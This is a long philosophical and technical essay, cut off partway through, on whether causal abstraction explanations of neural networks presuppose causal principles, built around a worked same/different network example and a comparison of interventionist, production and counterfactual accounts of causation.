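# Whether causal abstraction explanations of neural networks presuppose causal principles

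## Causal abstraction and the dispute over its causal assumptions

Causal abstraction explains a neural network's behaviour by matching the network to a simpler model. Researchers propose a short algorithm that might account for the behaviour, pair its steps with parts of the network, and then change both in corresponding ways. If the outputs continue to match, they take the algorithm to be a faithful simplification of the network. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and its vocabulary of variables, mechanisms and interventions comes from the formal study of cause and effect.

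Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how literally to take the causal vocabulary of causal abstraction. A neural network can be described as a long piece of arithmetic, and adding 2 and 3 is not usually thought to cause 5. It can also be described as a program running on a chip, where electrical states cause other electrical states. Whether a successful causal abstraction reveals causes, and whether it would be less valuable if it did not, depends on which description one starts from and what one means by a cause.

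### How a network computes, and what its numbers leave out

A feedforward network is a function that works in layers. The input is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice for that last step, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. The next layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it, and so on until the last layer gives the output. If *h* is the list of activations in one layer, *W* the table of weights leading out of it and *b* the list of constants, then

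$$h_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b).$$

Suppose a network has two inputs, 3 and 1. One unit has weights 1 and −1, so its activation is 2. Another has weights −1 and 1, so its sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. An output unit adds the two activations and gives 2. With inputs 2 and 7, the same network gives 5. Testing a few more inputs makes it clear that the network computes how far apart two numbers are, although nothing in it is labeled "difference".

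A reader can work out the idea behind a network this small from its weights. In a trained network, an optimisation procedure rather than a programmer sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples. A large network has billions of weights, but anyone with the file can still read every one and record every activation. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, therefore call networks "completely closed and controlled systems", without the usual problem in causal research that some relevant variables go unobserved.

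Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) concede in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network. They still lack an account that a person can follow and act on. Biochemistry would be the wrong level for understanding the mind, and a record of stimulus and response would leave out everything in between. The vision scientist David Marr called the level between these the algorithmic level, and interpretability researchers hope to describe networks at that level. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) extend the comparison with a thought experiment in which neuroscientists can record and alter every neuron in a brain at will, with unlimited precision. Many authors since the 1970s have argued that these neuroscientists would still be a long way from explaining thought.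 People who study artificial networks already have roughly this kind of access, limited only by computing power, so they are left with the problem of explanation alone.

### Models, interventions and the match between them

A structural causal model is a set of variables. Some variables, the inputs, get their values from outside the model, and each of the rest has a function that determines its value from other variables. A variable Y depends directly on a variable X if changing X, with everything else held fixed, can change what Y's function returns. Each direct dependence is drawn as an arrow in a diagram.

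A computational graph, which looks much the same on paper, shows the steps of a calculation as nodes, with arrows from each value to the values computed from it. To turn a network's computational graph into a structural causal model, one treats each activation as a variable and the formula for it as its function. This step adds no new fact about the network, which is one source of the later dispute. The network described this way is the low-level model. The simpler algorithm that researchers propose to explain it, written in the same form, is the high-level model.

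An intervention replaces the function that sets a variable, usually with a constant, and leaves all other functions alone. Consider an example adapted from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017). A room has a window and two lamps, and it is light if either lamp is lit or the sun is shining. Someone who walks in and finds the lamps dark can guess that it is daytime, since people light lamps at night. If they had unscrewed both bulbs themselves, the dark lamps would not be evidence of daytime, but they would find out whether the room is light without the lamps. In the model, unscrewing a bulb replaces the rule for that lamp with "off" and leaves the rule for the room unchanged.

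In an interchange intervention, a network runs on one input, but part of it is set to the value that part takes on another input. With the lamps, this would mean putting both in the state they were in yesterday without changing today's weather.

Now suppose that someone prefers a smaller model with a single variable for the lamps, "some lamp is lit". An alignment map is the function that translates network activations into values of high-level variables. Its counterpart for the room returns "yes" if at least one lamp is burning and "no" otherwise. Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when the smaller model matches the more detailed one under corresponding interventions, given such a map. There are two routes to compare. One can intervene on the lamps, work out what happens, and translate the result. Or one can translate the intervention, carry it out on the small model, and work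 out what happens there. Both must lead to the same place. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard, slightly simplified,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

where *L* and *H* are the low-level and high-level models, *i* is an intervention on *L*, ω(*i*) is its counterpart on *H*, τ is the alignment map, and "Run" stands for the values that all the variables end up with.

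The equation has to hold for every intervention on an agreed list. The list includes unscrewing both bulbs, because that corresponds to setting "some lamp is lit" to "no". It excludes unscrewing only one, because whether some lamp is lit then still depends on the other bulb, so no single setting of the high-level model corresponds to it. Whether a high-level model passes can therefore depend on which interventions are on the list, and much of the theory's development has been an argument about which ones to include.

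### From a theory of scale to a method for networks

The idea of grouping many small variables into a few large ones goes back at least to work by Simon and Ando in 1961. Rubenstein and colleagues gave it a general form, the "exact transformation", which is essentially the equation above with probabilities added. Their motivating example was a set of experiments in which diets raised or lowered patients' total cholesterol. Some experimenters found less heart disease with higher cholesterol, and others found more. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds with opposite effects on the heart, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease. A model that includes only the total therefore cannot match the effects of interventions in a model that separates the two kinds.

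*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern 2018) argues that this definition is too permissive. If the only allowed intervention is the one that does nothing, and all the probability is on a single background condition, then two unrelated models count as transformations of each other. Another example bears more directly on causation. In one model, a variable *X*₂ copies another, *X*₁. In the other model, the two variables have separate sources and no connection. If we allow only interventions on *X*₁ in the copying model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the unconnected model, then each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though *X*₁ causes *X*₂ in only one of them.

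Their remedy was to have the alignment map determine which interventions correspond, instead of leaving this open to choice. The strictest version, constructive abstraction, also requires separate clusters of low-level variables, one for each high-level variable, possibly with some variables left over and ignored. Every possible intervention on the high-level model must have a low-level counterpart. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a later treatment of the mathematics, still describes this definition as "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion of causal abstraction, of particular use for AI models.

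The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues turned the theory into an experimental routine for trained networks. The experimenter writes down a causal model that might explain the network's behaviour, searches for places in the network that could correspond to the model's variables, and tests each candidate with interchange interventions. The paper's example is a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that it adds the first two and then adds the third. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activations at the place suspected of holding the first sum with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues chose constructive abstraction partly because its clusters can be groups of neurons, and partly because the high-level model may have far fewer arrows than the network, where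 nearly everything in one layer feeds nearly everything in the next.

Clusters of whole neurons proved too coarse a unit of analysis, because in trained networks a single concept often spreads over many neurons and the same neurons carry several concepts. The 2025 theory paper by Geiger and colleagues therefore broadens interventions to include transforming a function into a new one, as well as replacing it with a constant. This lets researchers describe the activations in new coordinates, for instance by rotating them, and intervene on those coordinates as if they were variables. The framework also treats success as a matter of degree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts, so a hypothesis can be 90 per cent right. This version leaves out the probabilities used in the original theory,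 because trained networks always give the same output for the same input.

### What philosophers mean by a cause

So far, "cause" has meant one kind of dependence between variables. Philosophers think causation requires something more, but they disagree about what.

The interventionist account, due chiefly to James Woodward, holds that a cause is something one could in principle manipulate to change its effect. The position of the moon causes the tides because moving the moon would alter them, even though nobody can move it. On this view, explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it and being able to say what would have happened under different conditions. Woodward's definition of an intervention is stricter than the formal one. Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* quotes its four conditions. An intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* must cause *X* to take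 its value, override the other causes of *X*, affect *Y* only through *X*, and be statistically independent of anything that causes *Y* by a path that bypasses *X*. The definition itself uses the word "cause", so an intervention in Woodward's sense is a causal event, whereas the formal kind, which replaces a function with a constant, is an edit to a mathematical object.

The production account treats causation as a physical process in which one event brings about another. Two views come close to this: Wesley Salmon's theory of explanation, whose examples were mostly things like colliding billiard balls, and that of Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, who describe mechanisms through specific activities such as pushing and attracting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* discusses both alongside Stuart Glennan's proposal that, roughly,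 *X* causes *Y* when a mechanism connects them. The production and interventionist accounts disagree about absences. If a gardener goes away and the plants die, an interventionist can count her absence as a cause because the plants would have lived had she watered them, but no physical process runs from the absent gardener to the plants, as the production account requires.

A non-causal explanation relies on a mathematical or structural dependence. *Resisting Non-causal Explanations* (Bueno and Vivanco, 2019) responds to Marc Lange's book on such explanations. Lange gives the example of a mother who fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children because 23 is not divisible by three, regardless of the order in which she hands them out. The outcome still depends counterfactually on the number of strawberries, since she would have succeeded with 24. So a correct answer to a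 what-if question does not by itself show that the dependence is causal. Several philosophers, including Woodward, have therefore proposed extending the interventionist account of explanation from causes to counterfactual dependence of any kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that interventionists can accept non-causal explanations, while many who favour mechanisms hold that every explanation of why or how something happens is in some extended sense causal.

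### Three readings of one question

If the question is only about formal rules, there is little doubt that causal abstraction presupposes causal principles, because its definition uses variables, functions that determine their values, and the replacement of one function while the others stay fixed. But these rules can also be used where there are no causes. Rubenstein and colleagues introduce their models first as abstract mathematical objects and only then as tools for causal modelling. A model becomes causal, or "rooted in reality" in their phrase, when its interventions correspond to things that someone could do to the world, at least hypothetically, such as removing a light bulb. They also show that if the interventions on the detailed model have physical counterparts, so do those on the simple one, but abstraction cannot supply these counterparts where the detailed model lacks them.

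On the interventionist reading, whether the method needs causes that could in principle be manipulated depends on what the low-level model describes. If it describes a running program, a researcher who overwrites an activation in the computer's memory has manipulated something, and the output changes as a result. If it describes the function that the program computes, there is nothing in space or time to manipulate, though one can still say that the output would have been different had this value been different. Whether that amounts to causation or only to counterfactual dependence is a philosophical question. Interchange experiments cannot settle it, because they give the same results either way.

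The production reading requires a physical process, and some writers describe networks this way. In a passage that Buijsman quotes, Adrian Erasmus and colleagues call the signals between nodes in a network that analyzes mammograms "causal interactions". But the physical process runs through transistors and memory cells, and the nodes in the network's diagram need not correspond to separate pieces of hardware. Two chips may also carry out the same sums in a different order. An interchange test compares activations and outputs but does not trace the electrical route between them. A causal abstraction could therefore succeed in full without providing any information about production.

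It is easier to see how the answers differ if we imagine a clerk working out the output of a small network by hand, one activation per line. Suppose a colleague replaces one of the numbers, the clerk carries on from there, and the result at the bottom of the page changes. The formal rules apply without adjustment. An interventionist can say that the number on that line was a cause of the result, because the colleague changed the result by changing the number. A physical process also links the two, but it runs through the clerk's eyes and hand, and no arrow in the network's graph represents either. If we consider only the function she was computing, the formal rules still apply, but there is no production, and there is no manipulation unless one is willing to speak of intervening on numbers.

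On one side of the dispute, Geiger, Harding and Icard treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, in broadly the interventionist sense. They hold that explaining a system by an algorithm means showing that the algorithm's causal structure is an abstraction of the system's, and so learning what one would have to change in the system to change its behavior.

Buijsman holds that neural networks are abstract mathematical objects, linked to but distinct from the machines that run them, so strictly speaking networks contain no causes. On this view, explanations of a network's outputs rest on counterfactual dependence, so they resemble explanations in mathematics more than explanations in the causal sciences.

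The two positions are closer than they appear from these statements. Buijsman accepts that causal processes take place on the chip, and he does not object to researchers changing a network's values and watching the outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation, the relation between a system and the algorithm it carries out, as a relation between "two abstract objects, namely causal models", and say that any precise claim about a brain or a machine has to start by representing it mathematically. Both sides thus place a mathematical object between the hardware and the explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat that object as a description of something that has causes, whereas Buijsman treats it as what the explanation is about.

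## A small hand-built network: which assumptions the method uses

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate their account with a network of thirteen variables, small enough to check with pencil and paper. They chose its weights by hand so that a simple circuit would abstract it. We therefore cannot learn from the example whether simple circuits also abstract trained networks, but we can see every assumption used to match the circuit to the network.

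### The circuit and the network

The task comes from research on abstract thought in animals and children. A subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, either sameness or difference. The answer is yes for two identical shapes followed by two identical faces, or for two different shapes followed by two different faces. The answer is no if the objects are identical in only one of the pairs. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, while pigeons have not shown that they can. Some researchers have argued that such tasks require a mind that manipulates symbols, and that neural networks would not generalise correctly on them.

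The high-level model is a circuit that follows the obvious procedure. It has four binary inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, and three gates. Each gate is an XNOR, which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Gate *B*₁ compares *A*₁ with *A*₂, gate *B*₂ compares *A*₃ with *A*₄, and gate *C* compares *B*₁ with *B*₂.

The low-level model is a feedforward network with four inputs, *X*₁ to *X*₄, each of them 0 or 1. It has a first hidden layer *H*₁ to *H*₄, a second hidden layer *K*₁ to *K*₄, and one output, *Y*. Most of the weights are 1, −1 or 0, so it is easiest to write them into the sum that each unit computes:

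$$\begin{aligned}
H_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(X_1-X_2), & H_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(X_2-X_1),\\
H_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(X_3-X_4), & H_4&=\mathrm{ReLU}(X_4-X_3),\\
K_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(H_1+H_2-H_3-H_4), & K_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(H_3+H_4-H_1-H_2),\\
K_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(H_1+H_2), & K_4&=\mathrm{ReLU}(H_3+H_4),\\
Y&=\mathrm{ReLU}(K_1+K_2-0.99\,K_3-0.99\,K_4).
\end{aligned}$$

*H*₁ and *H*₂ are both 0 when the first pair matches, and exactly one of them is 1 when it does not. *H*₃ and *H*₄ work the same way for the second pair. In the next layer, *K*₃ and *K*₄ each hold the sum for one pair, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ hold the difference between these sums, one for each direction.

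The paper gives the weights from *K*₃ and *K*₄ to the output as 0.99 without a minus sign, which must be a misprint. On the input 1, 0, 0, 1 both pairs differ, so the answer should be yes, but positive weights would give an output of 1.98, which counts as a no. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues' formula for a larger version of the network subtracts the *K*₃ and *K*₄ terms. With inputs of 0 and 1, *K*₁ + *K*₂ alone would be enough, since it is 0 for a yes and 1 for a no. The larger version needs the subtraction because its objects are triangles, squares and pentagons, each coded as two arbitrary numbers, so the members of one mismatched pair can be further apart than the members of another. *K*₁ + *K*₂ is then positive even where the answer should be yes, and the subtraction cancels it.

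The alignment map passes the four inputs through unchanged. It gives *B*₁ the value 1 if *H*₁ and *H*₂ are equal and 0 if they differ, and it sets *B*₂ from *H*₃ and *H*₄ by the same rule. It gives *C* the value 1 if *Y* is zero or less and 0 if *Y* is positive, so an output of zero means yes. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.

### An exchange carried out in both models

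In the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not. The first hidden layer is then 0, 0, 0, 1 and the second is 0, 1, 0, 1, so *Y* is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means no. In the circuit, *B*₁ is 1, *B*₂ is 0 and *C* is 0, which also means no.

An interchange intervention needs another input, say 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair differs and the second matches, so *H*₁ and *H*₂ are 1 and 0, and the answer is again no. If we run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1 as before, but write 1 and 0 into *H*₁ and *H*₂, the first hidden layer becomes 1, 0, 0, 1. The two sums are equal, so *K*₁ and *K*₂ are 0, while *K*₃ and *K*₄ are both 1. The output total is −1.98, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the answer changes to yes.

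The corresponding step in the circuit is to run 1, 1, 0, 1 while holding *B*₁ at 0, its value on the other input. *B*₂ is also 0, so *C* is 1, which means yes. Both original runs ended in no, so the network cannot have carried this answer over from either of them.

With sixteen possible inputs, there are 256 ways to exchange the units for the first pair alone, and 4,096 ways to exchange the units for both pairs using two further runs. Trying them all is unnecessary because the second hidden layer depends only on the sums *H*₁ + *H*₂ and *H*₃ + *H*₄. *H*₁ and *H*₂ have equal weights in every unit of that layer, and so do *H*₃ and *H*₄. Each sum is 0 or 1 on every input, which leaves four cases.

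| *H*₁ + *H*₂ | *H*₃ + *H*₄ | *K*₁ to *K*₄ | *Y* | Network's answer | *B*₁, *B*₂ | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0 | yes |

The larger version has 81 inputs and more than half a million double exchanges, and Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies the match.

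Looking inside the network rules out hypotheses that fit all its inputs and outputs. The circuit answers yes exactly when an even number of its inputs are 1, so a rival circuit that first compares *A*₁ with *A*₃ and *A*₂ with *A*₄ gives the same answer on all sixteen input combinations. But no group of hidden units can represent the rival's comparison of *A*₁ with *A*₃. Every hidden unit is zero for both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0, although the first and third inputs match only in the first case.

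### What an exact match demands

The general condition is that translating the result of a low-level intervention gives the result of the matching high-level one. For the exchange above, the intervention on the network *N* sets the inputs to 1, 1, 0, 1 and the units *H*₁ and *H*₂ to 1 and 0. Its counterpart on the circuit *M* sets the inputs to 1, 1, 0, 1 and *B*₁ to 0. The condition then reads

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_{X=(1,1,0,1),\,H_1=1,\,H_2=0})\big)=\mathrm{Run}(M_{A=(1,1,0,1),\,B_1=0}).$$

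On the left, the run produces thirteen numbers, which the map τ turns into seven: 1, 1, 0 and 1 for the inputs, 0 for *B*₁, 0 for *B*₂ and 1 for *C*. On the right, the circuit produces the same seven numbers directly.

The equation must hold for every intervention that has a counterpart. An exact transformation must also meet two side conditions. First, every state of the circuit, and every intervention on it that the theory considers, must correspond to something in the network, so that no part of the circuit goes untested. Second, if one intervention on the network includes everything that another does, the same must be true of their counterparts.

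The phrase "that has a counterpart" matters even in this tiny example. Suppose someone sets both *H*₁ and *H*₂ to 1. The two units are equal, so by the rule above *B*₁ should be 1, meaning that the first pair matches. But the network then gives the opposite answer from the circuit. If the second pair matches, the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means no, but the circuit gives yes. If the second pair differs, the total is 1 − 2.97, which the ReLU turns into 0. That output means yes, but the circuit gives no.

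No input can produce this state, because *X*₁ − *X*₂ and *X*₂ − *X*₁ cannot both be positive. Geiger, Harding and Icard address such cases in a footnote, which limits constructive abstraction to interventions constrained by what happens when the network runs on its inputs. The longer theory paper builds this restriction into the map by leaving it undefined for any combination of values that no input produces. So the circuit is an exact abstraction of the network over the states that the network can reach. Because it describes the network incorrectly outside those states, someone who wanted to know how the network responds to arbitrary interventions would need a different model.

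Within those limits, we can derive the circuit from the network using three operations, which Geiger and colleagues show are enough for any alignment of this type. First, we remove the second hidden layer, so that *Y* depends directly on the first. Second, we merge *H*₁ and *H*₂ into a single variable with the possible values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and do the same for *H*₃ and *H*₄. Third, we treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as one value, "different". This is legitimate because *H*₁ and *H*₂ have equal weights in the next layer, so the two cases have the same effect on every later unit.

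Geiger and colleagues connect this merging of values with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and someone shows it a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. "Different" is to (1, 0) as red is to crimson. In the network, though, the weights determine the right level of detail, and finding it doesn't require assuming a principle about causes.

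### Direction, solutions and replaceable functions

Geiger and colleagues formally define a causal model as a set of variables with one function for each, then derive the arrows from those functions. An arrow runs from *X*₁ to *H*₁ because the function for *H*₁ depends on *X*₁, and none runs back because the function for *X*₁ does not depend on *H*₁.

This asymmetry is a real assumption, and normal runs do not always reveal it. If one unit copied another, a modeller could write the equation in either direction and every normal run would come out the same. The two versions would give different results if someone overwrote the copy, because in one of them the original would change too. In the hand-built network, the order of calculation determines the direction. A computer can calculate *H*₁ before or after *H*₃, so there is no arrow between them.

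The condition also refers to "the" result of a run, so the equations should have exactly one solution. Halpern, in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, explains that models without feedback always do, because one can order the variables so that none depends on a later one and solve for them in that order. Models with feedback may not. If *X* and *Y* are binary and each copies the other, then both can be 0 or both can be 1. Some models with feedback still have exactly one solution. For example, if *X* equals *Y* and *Y* equals −*X*, both must be 0.

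Geiger, Harding and Icard rule out feedback for simplicity, but the theory doesn't need this restriction. In the longer paper, a run yields a set of solutions, which may be empty. Abstraction can also introduce loops into a model that had none. For example, Geiger and colleagues take a program that sorts a list by repeated passes and merge everything that happens at each position into one variable, which makes the positions depend on each other in both directions. Causal abstraction therefore doesn't require unique solutions, although feedforward networks have them.

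Interventions change one function at a time, so the functions must be separable. With two lamps, we have to check whether this holds. If the lamps are wired in series, unscrewing one bulb also puts out the other, so a model with an independent rule for each lamp is wrong. The network as written cannot fail in this way, because its functions are separate entries in a list, and changing the entry for *H*₁ does not change the entry for *H*₂.

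### Interventions that combine in an orderly way

The theory also relies on two rules about successive interventions. The order of interventions on different variables makes no difference, so setting *H*₁ and then *H*₃ produces the same network as setting *H*₃ first. If two interventions set the same variable, the later one replaces the earlier one.

A set of operations that combines in this way is an intervention algebra. Interventions that set a variable to a constant obviously follow the rules, but the theory also allows operations that turn an old function into a new one, and some of these do not. For example, one operation reverses a binary unit, so that 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0. Performing it twice restores the original unit, but under the rule the unit should still be reversed after the second operation. An operation that fixes the tens digit of a number and leaves the other digits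 alone does follow the rules. One can therefore treat the tens digit as a separate variable, even though the model has only the whole number. The same reasoning justifies the rotated coordinates that researchers use in trained networks, as well as more contrived translations, such as the one Geiger, Harding and Icard need to match their circuit to an alternative one.

This algebra is not specifically causal. Geiger and colleagues remark that it also occurs in formal logic and in the theory of programming languages, where it describes changes to the value assigned to a variable. They add that every intervention algebra has the structure of some set of such reassignments. A logician who lets *x* stand for 2 and then for 3 follows the same rules as an experimenter who overwrites an activation twice.

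### Composition and effectiveness

Galles and Pearl tried to capture everything that structural causal models imply about counterfactuals in a few axioms, which they set out in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998). Write *Y*ₓ(*u*) for the value that *Y* takes on input *u* when someone sets *X* to *x*. The two main axioms are

$$\text{Effectiveness:}\quad X_{xw}(u)=x$$

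$$\text{Composition:}\quad W_x(u)=w \;\Rightarrow\; Y_{xw}(u)=Y_x(u).$$

Effectiveness is the principle that a variable set to *x* has the value *x*, whatever else is set. Composition is the principle that forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. For example, on the input 1, 1, 0, 1, *H*₃ and *H*₄ are 0 and 1. If an experimenter writes those values into the units during that run, the output is still 0.01.

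Any acyclic computational graph satisfies both effectiveness and composition. Effectiveness holds because the intervention replaces the node's function with a constant. Composition holds because setting *W* to the value *w* it already had doesn't change the input to any other node. When the graph is evaluated in order, every node before *W* receives the same numbers as in the undisturbed run, so it returns the same value. *W* is set to *w*, so each later node also receives the same numbers as before, and the output is the same. If an interpretability researcher patches a network with activations from the same input and the output changes, the cause is a bug in the code, not a violation of a causal law.

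The axioms are less trivial for systems whose equations have to be estimated. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) study programs that learn to alter pictures, for example by changing a handwritten digit to a two while keeping its colour. The programs only approximate the mechanisms behind the images, so composition and effectiveness can fail, and the researchers measure how well they hold. They also measure reversibility, an axiom that excludes certain effects of feedback. One biased model scored low on reversibility, and the image lost its colour and identity.

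Composition can also fail in an exactly specified program. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) describes a logic for arbitrary simulation programs that is weaker than earlier logics of causal conditionals, and adds composition only for a restricted class. For example, suppose a program writes 1 into cell *a*, copies *a* into cell *b*, and then writes 0 into *a*. It ends with *a* at 0 and *b* at 1. But if *a* is held at 0 throughout, the value it would have ended with anyway, *b* ends at 0.

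Composition failed because one cell, *a*, held two values in a single run. Giving *a* a separate variable for each moment restores it. In a feedforward network each unit receives its value once per run, so composition already holds under the usual choice of variables. "True by construction" therefore means true given a suitable description, which someone has to supply.

Galles and Pearl proved that composition and effectiveness are complete for feedback-free models, meaning that every counterfactual statement in their language that holds in all such models follows from these two axioms. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) points out that the proof also needs ordinary logic and two more axioms, definiteness and uniqueness, which together require each variable to have exactly one value. Halpern reworked the system and replaced Galles and Pearl's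 fixed ordering of the variables with a general axiom that rules out loops, in which a chain of influence leads back to its starting point. His theorem assumes that each variable has finitely many possible values, so it does not directly cover the network, whose activations can be any real number. However, the argument that composition and effectiveness hold in a feedforward network does not depend on how many values a unit can take.

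### Principles for inferring causes from data

By "causal assumptions", scientists often mean the principles that connect causes with statistics. People who try to recover a causal graph from observations rely mainly on three of these principles.

The common cause principle holds that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, some third thing causes both, and the correlation disappears once we account for it. The causal Markov condition generalises this idea. It holds that a variable is statistically independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. Faithfulness, roughly the converse, holds that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph, which excludes coincidences such as two influences that exactly cancel.

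The exact definition of causal abstraction contains no probabilities, so these principles cannot be expressed in it and it does not rely on them. The hand-built example even violates faithfulness under the most natural distribution of inputs, four independent tosses of a fair coin. If we record all seven variables without intervening, *B*₁ is 1 half the time whether *A*₁ is 0 or 1, so the two are statistically independent despite the arrow between them. Every other pair of variables is also independent. Knowing any three inputs does not help in guessing *C*, although changing any single input always reverses it. The abstraction is exact even though a standard search procedure that begins by looking for correlated pairs would draw no arrows.

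Changing the data can violate the other two principles. Suppose the inputs are chosen so that *X*₁ and *X*₃ agree nine times out of ten. The two variables are then correlated, although neither affects the other and the model contains no common cause. This violates the common cause principle and, for this graph, the causal Markov condition, but the weights and every row of the table above stay the same. Deeper in the network, the principles hold trivially. *H*₁ and *H*₂ are never both 1, so they are correlated when the inputs are coin tosses. But *X*₁ and *X*₂ together fix the values of both units, so no correlation remains once those inputs are known.

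Researchers need these principles when they do not know the causal arrows and can only observe, whereas those who study neural networks can read the arrows from the program and make any changes they like. Related work on causal models had already separated these two situations. *Axioms of causal relevance* contrasts earlier probabilistic accounts with its own axioms, which do not refer to probabilities or to order in time. The axioms apply to statements that changing one variable will not alter another while a third is held fixed.

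The method does need probabilities when the match is only approximate. Calling a hypothesis 90 per cent right requires deciding how much weight each intervention gets, so Geiger and colleagues attach a probability distribution to the list of interventions. The choice of distribution can matter a great deal, because a hypothesis that fails on some exchanges still scores well if the distribution seldom includes them. But the distribution describes the experimenter's tests and is not a hypothesis about how correlations in the world arise.

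### Causal principles or rules for functions

The method still makes three formal assumptions, namely that dependence has a direction, that functions can be replaced separately, and that interventions combine in an orderly way. All three hold in the hand-built network because of how Geiger, Harding and Icard defined it. An epidemiologist who made the same assumptions about diet and heart disease could be wrong.

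Several results suggest that these assumptions are rules for functions, or for counterfactuals in general, which causal modelling happens to use. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* notes that logicians already knew composition as "cautious monotonicity". In that form it applies to conditionals of any kind: "if *A*, then *B*" and "if *A*, then *C*" together imply "if *A* and *B*, then *C*". Galles and Pearl observed that composition and effectiveness also hold in David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. In that theory, "if *A* were the case, *B* would be" is true when, of the possible worlds where *A* is true, *B* holds in those most similar to ours. This definition does not involve causes. Galles and Pearl concluded that, for models without feedback, the causal interpretation adds no restrictions beyond those of Lewis's theory.

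Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, found that this conclusion needs qualifying. Feedback-free causal models do add something to Lewis's framework, because they satisfy reversibility, which his framework does not guarantee. They correspond exactly to the subclass of Lewis's structures in which the variables have a suitable order. Within that subclass, the two approaches agree on every statement in Galles and Pearl's language. That language excludes conditionals with "or" in the if-clause, such as "if *H*₁ or *H*₂ had been 1", because no single setting of the variables corresponds to them. Halpern also showed that the two approaches no longer agree for models with feedback and unique solutions, and that neither framework then contains the other.

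For a feedforward network, the causal formalism adds only an order among the variables to a general logic of counterfactuals. The axioms hold whether someone thinks that *H*₁ causes *Y* and reads this order as running from cause to effect, or thinks that the network is only arithmetic and reads it as the order in which to do the calculations.

In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) give a mathematical theory of counterfactuals that does not require interventions, and describe the two as "orthogonal concepts". Icard also co-wrote both papers on causal abstraction by Geiger and colleagues. If counterfactuals do not need interventions, a true statement about what the output would have been does not by itself commit anyone to a causal reading of the network.

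Geiger, Harding and Icard would reply that a computation is more than a function. The three-gate circuit and its rival with the pairs rearranged compute the same function from four inputs to a yes or no, yet they are different computations. Telling them apart requires saying which intermediate steps there are, what depends on what, and what would happen if a step came out differently. In their view, such a description is already causal, and anyone who offers a computational explanation commits to one, at least implicitly. They note that programmers debugging code routinely talk about which variable caused an error.

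The argument shows that causal abstraction needs more structure than a bare function has, but not that the extra structure is causal. A proof or a long division also has intermediate steps in a definite order, and one can ask what the last line would have been if an earlier one had been different. Applying the method to the hand-built network assumes a structured calculation, which both a causal modeller and a mathematician can accept.

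The assumptions can be refuted once someone claims that a particular machine runs the network. An optimising compiler might combine several steps, so that no memory cell ever holds the value of *H*₁. The output would be the same on all sixteen inputs, and the written network would still obey every axiom, but an engineer could not overwrite *H*₁ on that machine. Another machine might use the same cell for *H*₁ and then for *K*₁, so that holding the cell at one value would disturb both. Whether the written functions correspond to parts that someone can change separately therefore depends on the hardware and the compiled program.

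## Trained networks: what interventions show that reading out information does not

The designer of a hand-built network knows what each unit is for, but training leaves no such record. Researchers who propose an algorithm for a trained network therefore have to test whether any part of the network carries the algorithm's variables. They can record the activations and see what information can be recovered from them, or they can change the activations and see what happens to the output. The two methods often identify the same part of the network. Where they disagree, we can ask whether causal abstraction succeeds as explanation because it uses interventions.

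### Information that a network holds but does not use

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations without changing the network. If a probe can recover a word's part of speech from one layer, that layer carries information about parts of speech.

The addition network from the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues also shows the weakness of this evidence, because a probe can read information from a unit that has no effect on the output. A version with three hidden units is easy to check:

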